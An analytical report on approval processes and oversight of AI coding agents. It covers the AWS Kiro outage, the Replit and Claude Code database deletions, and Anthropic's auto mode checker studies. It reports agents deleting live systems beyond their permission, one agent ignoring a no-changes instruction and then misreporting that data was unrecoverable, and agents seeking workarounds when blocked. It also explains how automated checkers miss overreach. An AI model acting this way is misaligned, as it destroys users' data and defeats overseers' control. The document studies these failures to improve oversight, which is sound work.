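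The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data, not code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went through automatic and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everybody else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release detection rules in stages. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it out.

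The definition of this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, and when the program went to check it, it read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the validator was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file. A human reviewer who compared the file with the same definition would have approved it too. The 12 automatic test cases had not exposed the problem because they all accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike had trusted the validator partly because earlier rules of this type had worked. But none of those rules had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

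Running the file on an ordinary Windows computer would have crashed it, and this would have been a much more independent check because it didn't depend on anyone's assumption about the number of inputs. Staged release applies the same idea to live systems by sending a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing breaks. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Starting with its own computers might have spared customers altogether.

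CrowdStrike has since started releasing detection rules in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. A person or program still has to decide whether to continue after each stage. That decision is much easier than approving the file, because crashed computers are easier to spot than a missing 21st input.

Knight had also installed its code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days. This gave it no protection, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and no customer orders were using the new feature. The first test with customer orders came on all eight servers at once. A staged release works only if the first machines use the change and someone waits long enough to see the result.

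### The outages of November 2026

Sometimes even months of live use don't reveal a defect. Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed in 74 countries in November 2026 because of a defect from a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft (2026) explained that the defect made servers unresponsive under heavy load. This happened when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

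Microsoft considered that combination normal, so the people approving the July update and the November maintenance would have had no obvious reason to refuse. A staged release would have caught the defect only if the first servers had faced a similar load.

Several other large systems failed within a week. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had delays processing transactions on 16 November. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day.

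*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Many people suspected a common cause, but the companies also said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. Large companies have outages fairly often, so several in one week could be a coincidence, with the later ones drawing more attention after the first.

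AI may still be indirectly connected through security repairs. In October, researchers using OpenAI's technology found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that governments and companies took sites offline on 21 October. Details of a flaw leaked while engineers were still rushing to repair it, and attempted attacks surged, according to Booth (2026) in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*. A company whose change board met once a week would have had to leave its website exposed for days or take it offline.

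Rushed repairs can also cause failures. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to repairs made after the PHP alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that its network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, but outsiders can't check what happened on a classified network. On the day of the outage, US authorities were already urging organisations to install another repair, for a flaw in Java that a security startup had found with AI's help.

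Suppose an unrepaired website has a 2% chance each day of a break-in that would cost $1 million, so each day of waiting costs $20,000 on average. Suppose also that the repair has a 5% chance of causing an outage that would cost $200,000, or $10,000 on average. An approval review that takes a day would cost more than it saves, even if it caught every faulty repair. A staged release that takes an hour would add about $830 in expected break-in losses, but would save $5,000 if it prevented half the expected outage losses.

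If attackers don't know about a flaw, the daily risk might be a hundred times lower. Waiting a day would then cost only $200, and a careful review could easily be worthwhile. Whether the same approval is useful or harmful can therefore change from one week to the next. As AI finds flaws faster, more repairs will probably be urgent, and attackers can also use AI to exploit published flaws faster.

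DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. That would require a colleague available to review a repair at any hour, tests that finish in minutes, and a small group of servers that always receives changes first. It would also require somebody on duty who already has permission to stop the release or disconnect the system. A separate emergency procedure lets an organisation skip its slow approval board, but staff then have to make urgent changes using a process they have rarely practised.

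## Amazon's outages and the missing second approval

Requiring a colleague to approve every change protects a system only if changes can't reach it another way. In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, took a live service offline without the second person's approval normally required for its changes. Amazon's online shop had a series of outages the following March. Newspapers reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, but Amazon says it introduced no such rule.

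### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they are spending on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China. The cause became public in February 2026 through a Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the incident. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding an environment from nothing is often a reasonable way to repair a test system, because no customers are using it.

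Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times had reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

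### How the second approval dropped out

Amazon publishes a full analysis of only about one incident a year, according to The Stack, so outsiders have to piece together how the outages happened. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push a change. But it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made those broader than expected. Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user configures it differently.

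The authorisation prompt goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the task, while the sign-off involves at least one other person, who might question the deletion of a live service. The published accounts don't show whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion.

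The sign-off was probably skipped because of how cloud systems control access. An engineer takes on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and the system checks each command against that role. If the role allows deletion, the system carries out the command whether an engineer planned it carefully or an agent just generated it. Companies usually enforce a colleague's approval in the separate software that moves new code onto live servers. An agent that can send commands directly to the live environment bypasses that software.

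An engineer with the same role could also have skipped the approval, but would probably have hesitated, mentioned it to a colleague or waited for a quiet hour before deleting a live service. A company can leave a role with too many permissions for years without harm if the people who hold it rarely use them all, but an agent may use any permission that helps it reach its goal. The software architect Kashif Nazir argues in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) that insecure AI-written code is a smaller worry than "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through".

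Giving each agent its own identity lets a company restrict the agent without restricting the engineer. Amazon now does this, and its logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named person, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. However, if a rule requires approval from an identity other than the author's, an engineer could approve a change written by their own agent. A two-person rule therefore has to check that different people are behind the two identities.

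### User error or AI error

Amazon mainly argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with none. That is right about the permission, but a person or an agent also had to choose to delete the environment. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described agent behavior that closely resembles the December event. He said an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it. Telling the agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine got much better results by explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. If agents are prone to this, it matters that an agent held the role, and calling its involvement a "coincidence" is too strong.

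*AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, also objects to the word "misconfigured". The Financial Times had reported that Amazon treated AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions, so the agent's broad access was part of the design. Both descriptions could be true. The engineer's role may have been broader than anyone intended, and the agent may have inherited it by design. In that case, correcting that one role would not stop agents from inheriting other roles that are too broad.

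Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro, and Last Week in AWS criticised the company for defending its AI tools more energetically than it defended its engineers. Engadget reported that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper may have resented it.

Amazon's response fits both explanations. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to review access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't define "peer" or make clear whether the rule covered an agent's access.

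### The March outages and the disputed rule

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shop began showing wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A second outage three days later reportedly lost Amazon 6.3 million orders. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

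The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail technology managers discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account of a document prepared for the meeting. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference beforehand. That person may have been trying to protect the company's AI programme, or may have known the incidents better and been correcting a mistake.

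The sign-off rule comes from the same reporting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers already needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. But Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes an email saying that the company would use the meeting partly to introduce such a requirement, and reports that Amazon denied having one.

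| Point | Staff or internal documents, as reported | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| December outage | Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment | User error, because a role was too broad |
| Peer review for access to live AWS systems | – | Confirmed, as a response to December |
| Cause of the retail outages | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a longer trend | One incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code |
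| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Required for junior and mid-level engineers | False |
| Extra approvals on about 335 critical retail systems | Required for 90 days | Not mentioned in its published correction |

Amazon wrote that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, and that reports of new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools" were false. The last row of the table may explain how that denial fits with the internal documents. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes a note from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, announcing "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of Amazon's store. If the extra approvals covered every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule about AI. Most likely, Amazon temporarily tightened review of its critical retail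 systems, and the senior sign-off was a proposal that Amazon dropped or that reporters described too broadly.

The two accounts of the cause also cover different periods, which reduces the apparent conflict between them. The internal document covered incidents since the previous summer, while Amazon's count covers only the few outages the meeting reviewed, all from a single week. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several incidents in the longer period and to only one in that week.

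In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nonetheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to justify. An engineer who opened the wiki directly would have found the same outdated text, but might also have seen when it was last edited.

A senior sign-off might not have helped in that case. A senior engineer who knew the page was out of date would probably have objected, but one who saw only the resulting change might have approved it. The engineer making the change would also have had to label it as AI-assisted, which isn't obvious when the AI only answered a question. Amazon concluded that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Staged release limits that spread even if every reviewer misses the mistake.

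### Two deleted databases

Two smaller accidents are easier to follow because the owners of the data described them publicly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin got the data back by restoring an earlier version.

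Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation. Nothing outside the agent enforced it, so the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports a similar accident from 2026. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish live parts of the system from those that were safe to delete. It erased the site's network, its services and a database holding years of course data, when it was only supposed to clean up duplicates. AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. He wrote afterwards that letting the agent both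 make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

| | Cost Explorer | Lemkin's database | Grigorev's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's way | A sign-off that direct access bypassed | An instruction in the chat | Little, once the agent could execute its own changes |
| The user's approval | Unclear | Would have prevented it | Might not have prevented it |
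| A second person's approval | Probably | Probably | Only if that person recognised the live system |
| No permission to delete live systems | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| A backup | Might have shortened the outage | Recovered the data | AWS helped recover the data |

Having already forbidden changes, Lemkin would have refused a request to delete the database. But Grigorev, if asked for permission to remove duplicate resources, would probably have agreed, because removing duplicates was the aim. Approval would have helped only if the prompt had prominently named the live database. A person who shares the mistaken belief behind an action has little reason to stop it, as was the case with Citibank's approvers in the Revlon payment.

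Narrower permissions don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. Deleting a live database is so rare that someone can grant the permission separately each time. This takes an engineer perhaps ten minutes, and the person granting it has a good reason to ask what the deletion is for. Permissions are less useful against mistakes in work the agent needs to do all day, such as editing the wrong records. There the owner depends mostly on backups, which can turn a permanent loss into an interruption, provided the agent's credentials can't delete them too.

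Amazon gives its cloud customers similar advice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders. It also covers standing permissions, where somebody approves a type of operation once and later operations of that type need no further approval. AWS warns that a standing permission without limits effectively removes oversight from a whole class of operations. The engineer's overly broad role in December worked much like such a permission, though nobody seems to have realised they were granting one.

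### Sign-off at the volume of AI-written code

Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six colleagues who each make three changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, reviewing takes four and a half hours a day. If AI tools double the number of changes, reviewing takes nine hours, and the engineer has to skim or let the queue grow.

Several surveys suggest this is already happening, though most come from companies with products to sell. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies by Undo, which sells debugging tools. On average, they said 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it, and 81% had experienced an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. A 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, cited by Nolan, found that almost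 30% of senior engineers spent most of the time AI had saved them fixing its output, compared with 17% of junior engineers. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

Amazon's managers have described human review rather differently. SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe* quotes Steve Tarcza, a director in Amazon's retail business, as saying in April that "nothing ships without someone looking at it and validating it". Two months later, Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, then do an acceptable job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". If Brandwine is right, Tarcza's team could check everything before it ships and still catch fewer errors over time.

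A senior reviewer is also supposed to know things the author doesn't, but that knowledge may be getting scarcer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team that builds Claude Code has a complete picture of its code, now that the agent writes about 90% of it. A senior engineer who has never worked closely with a piece of code may review it little better than a junior one.

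Still, a sign-off rule could reduce outages even if reviewers catch few errors. Engineers who know that a senior colleague will ask about a change may test it better, and the extra work may lead them to make fewer changes. This effect can fairly be called "controlled friction", but the rule also delays good changes and urgent repairs. Requiring sign-off only for risky changes would provide most of the benefit with fewer delays.

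Reviewing only the risky actions saves a lot of time. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which three would delete something live. Reviewing every action for 30 seconds takes 83 hours, while reviewing just those three for ten minutes each takes half an hour. The company then depends on whatever sorts the actions. AWS recommends fixed rules for this, because text planted by an attacker could cause an AI model to label a dangerous action as safe. Fixed rules can easily detect a deletion, but they are worse at detecting a harmless-looking setting that will bring down the checkout page.

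### Results since March

The 90-day reset should have ended around June 2026, but there don't seem to be any public figures on whether it worked. Fewer incidents over the summer wouldn't be strong evidence that it did, because Amazon imposed the reset after a week with four high-severity incidents, and almost any later period would look better. Amazon could learn more by comparing the 335 systems with its other retail systems over the same months, and by counting the changes reviewers rejected and recording the reasons.

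The best recent figures come from Anthropic, which took the opposite approach. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team aims for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert undoes a change already merged into the shared code. AI agents review every change, other agents vote on the problems they find, and failed tests block the change. A classifier then decides how much human review the change needs, if any. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

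That is encouraging, but if changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts still rose by 20%. The team had no comparison group, and its models and tests may have improved during the same months. A low revert rate can also mean nobody has noticed the faults yet.

paddo's main objection is that the same family of models writes and reviews the code. In paddo's own logs, a different company's or family's model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One blogger's logs aren't a representative sample, and a second review by Claude might have found some of those bugs as well. But the result is what one would expect if a model tends to miss in review what it missed in writing.

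Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that Amazon's revised guidelines for engineers emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. This may remove one reason to give an agent an unsuitable task. But the change doesn't restore a second approval, and better code review doesn't either when an agent can act directly on a live system. In published accounts of the December outage, Kiro deleted an existing environment, so a team that measured its safety by the share of code changes it reverted might not have counted the outage.

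## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

Many coding agents, including Amazon's Kiro, can ask the programmer who assigned the task to approve each action in advance. In 2026 Anthropic tested how well people respond to these prompts when the commands are dangerous, and tested the software that was about to take over the approvals on the same commands.

### How the prompt and its replacement work

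By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. For example, if a programmer asked it to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, Claude would list the branches on the team's shared server, pick the ones that looked old and write a command to delete them. It would then show the programmer the command and wait for a yes or no. Programmers could face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

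Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions so the programmer doesn't have to, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival coding tool Cursor, cited approval fatigue as a reason for launching a similar feature. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found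 that commercial agents tend to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant approval requests.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can mostly read files and edit those in the project folder without review by the checker. Most other actions go to the checker, which receives the programmer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's previous actions, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into approving something. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages. One drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

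The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more slowly through the actions the first flagged. In a March test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries another way. The programmer gets a notification and can still approve the action. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the manual prompts come back. Programmers can also write rules that force a prompt for particular commands.

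So unless the programmer has written such rules, auto mode mostly prompts a person about actions the software has already blocked. The person can overrule these blocks when they are false alarms. But if the software wrongly allows a dangerous command, it runs without a prompt, and the person can stop it only if they happen to be watching and interrupt in time.

### One dangerous command per tester

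Before changing the default, Anthropic ran a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

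The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This measures approval fatigue, which explains fairly little of the gap between people and software. If the testers had kept catching 17% of dangerous commands, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and the software would still have caught five times as many. Even at the start they missed five in six, so either they weren't reading the prompts or they couldn't tell which commands were dangerous.

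The decline may also be partly due to differences between testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the beginning. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

### What the person adds to the software

Anthropic published each side's total and the number of commands that only one side caught. The rest follows by subtraction.

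| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software alone missed 116 commands. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have reduced the misses to 110. The tester would therefore have stopped six more of the 1,053 commands, although a log of the testers' rejections would have listed 143. Adding the software to the testers' review would have cut the misses from 910 to 110.

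If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the software missed, but they caught six. Chance would produce a shortfall that large less than once in a hundred such experiments, so people and software probably tended to miss the same commands. That isn't very surprising, since both were judging the text of a command, and some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that the software always misses could account for most of its misses, and a different set of commands might give a different overlap.

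The approval prompt would have added little even if its catches had been independent. It stops only one dangerous command in seven, so it would have made 16 extra catches and left 100 misses instead of 110.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer spends five seconds on each prompt. Without the software, the programmer catches one dangerous command per roughly 7,400 prompts, which takes ten hours and costs about $400 at $40 an hour. With the software also checking, the programmer must review about 175,000 prompts to make one extra catch, which takes 244 hours and costs almost $10,000, about 24 times as much. The programmer's review could still be worth paying for where a single command can delete a company's live database, but not where it only protects a scratch folder.

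### What the testers couldn't know

The testers did not own the code, so they had only the command on the screen to judge by and nothing to lose if it ran. A programmer who wanted to tidy up the branches on their own laptop would know that deleting the team's branches is wrong. These differences suggest that real programmers would do better than 13.6%. But they also see these prompts for months, in the middle of other work, with nobody evaluating them, so they could do worse.

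The choice of a *clearly* dangerous command also suited the software, which has a long list of rules about what to block. It's harder to judge a command that would be fine if the programmer had asked for it.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results give a precise average catch rate, between about 12% and 16%, but can't show whether some people reliably catch such commands. The average would be the same if one tester in ten caught every dangerous command and the other nine caught 4%. A company would want to know this because it could then assign the prompts to the people who catch the most.

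In March, Anthropic tested the checker on subtler cases, using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The checker missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the checker has changed since. These cases can't be used to compare the checker with people, because they include only actions that an employee rejected or somebody flagged later, not the ones nobody noticed.

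In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, an employee might write "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the checker would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The employee knows whether the request went that far. That knowledge is the one advantage a person at the prompt has over the software, and the testers had no chance to use it.

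### Stating the limits beforehand

A programmer can also give the software this knowledge at the start. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checkers of three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files. The requests left out important limits, for example that the agent should delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of the 52 that were fine. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 actions that went too far, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

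The researchers then stated the limits in each request and resubmitted the same actions. The miss rate of Claude Code's checker fell from 67% (the result of a repeat run, slightly worse than the first) to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, none tried to exceed them.

These miss rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the tasks were deliberately vague. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule they broke appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had looked up, so the checker had no stated rule to check them against. Adding a short statement of what the user wanted improved the results, but using a stronger model did not reliably do so.

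The statements were complete and correct because the researchers wrote them from the answer key, and real users' statements may not be. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

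In Yan's study, participants who could set rules for an assistant chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in a group that had no rules and reviewed every action individually. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that people who can set limits won't necessarily set them.

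If a programmer tells Claude not to publish any changes, the checker treats that as a reason to block them, a safeguard Jason Lemkin did not have when Replit's agent deleted the live database. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### Studies of people supervising agents

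Yan's participants blocked 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were overreach, so participants had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and nobody has tested them separately.

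Cutting the number of prompts doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. That group blocked 54% of the overreaches, no better than the people who saw all 18 actions. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, in which case cutting them couldn't have reduced it.

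Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted errors in an agent's finished code instead of in its commands (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Each of the 36 participants completed six Python tasks with the agent. In two of the six, the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

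In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task when they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes when they found it. Even 5.8 minutes is far longer than a programmer spends on a command prompt, which may be why the catch rate was higher than in Anthropic's test.

Participants caught 28% of the defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had performed. The improvement may have come from the feedback or just from practice. Seeing the agent's code fail also seemed to improve supervision, but only very briefly. Immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one faultless task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Both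 samples are small.

A clearer display may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Similarly, the London trader at Citigroup dismissed hundreds of warnings and then clicked past a correct total.

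Surveys can show whether people think they read permission requests, but they can't measure a catch rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. Only 48% said they read them carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

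Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly better, at 61%. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so a team that relies on its careful code reviewers to supervise an agent may be checking only the code it writes, not the commands it runs.

People seem to add more when they and the software look at different evidence. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In between 8% and 18% of all corrections, the person caught an error they hadn't made themselves. The paper gives no count of the errors everyone missed, but a physicist who sees an impossible measurement is a more independent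 check than a programmer who reads the same command as the software.

### Commands and whole plans

Programmers can also have Claude research a task and propose a plan before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of the individual commands Claude asks permission to run.

People probably pay attention to plans because a plan is in ordinary language, comes once per task, and covers work the programmer usually has an opinion about. Developers' accounts of their own interventions support this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a bad approach, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did part of their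 supervising in advance, by setting limits and planning with the agent.

But the rejection rate doesn't show how often people catch bad plans. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, since the button keeps Claude planning and lets the user explain what to change. Users may have rejected many of the 39% as a matter of taste or because they changed their minds. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. To find out whether people catch dangerous plans, someone would have to plant a harmful step in some of them and count the rejections, as Anthropic did with commands.

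Approving the plan also can't replace checking the commands, because an agent can do damage while carrying out a sensible plan, as Grigorev's did.

Experienced users approve individual steps less often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this shows that they monitor the work instead of approving it in advance.

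That's plausible, though an agent that runs without approvals may also need interrupting more often. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which again is about the direction of the work. Watching is a weak defence against a single destructive command, because a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, which avoids the artificial setting of the experiment but has other problems. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

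These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept the manual prompts may have been doing riskier work. The grading model may have made mistakes too, but these would bias the comparison only if they differed between the two groups.

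Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and Anthropic sells that work. But Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate and wrote that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A slightly favourable choice of commands couldn't explain the 75-point gap in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that software beats a person clicking through routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about a programmer who knows the system and has a reason to look.

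### Keeping a person for production changes

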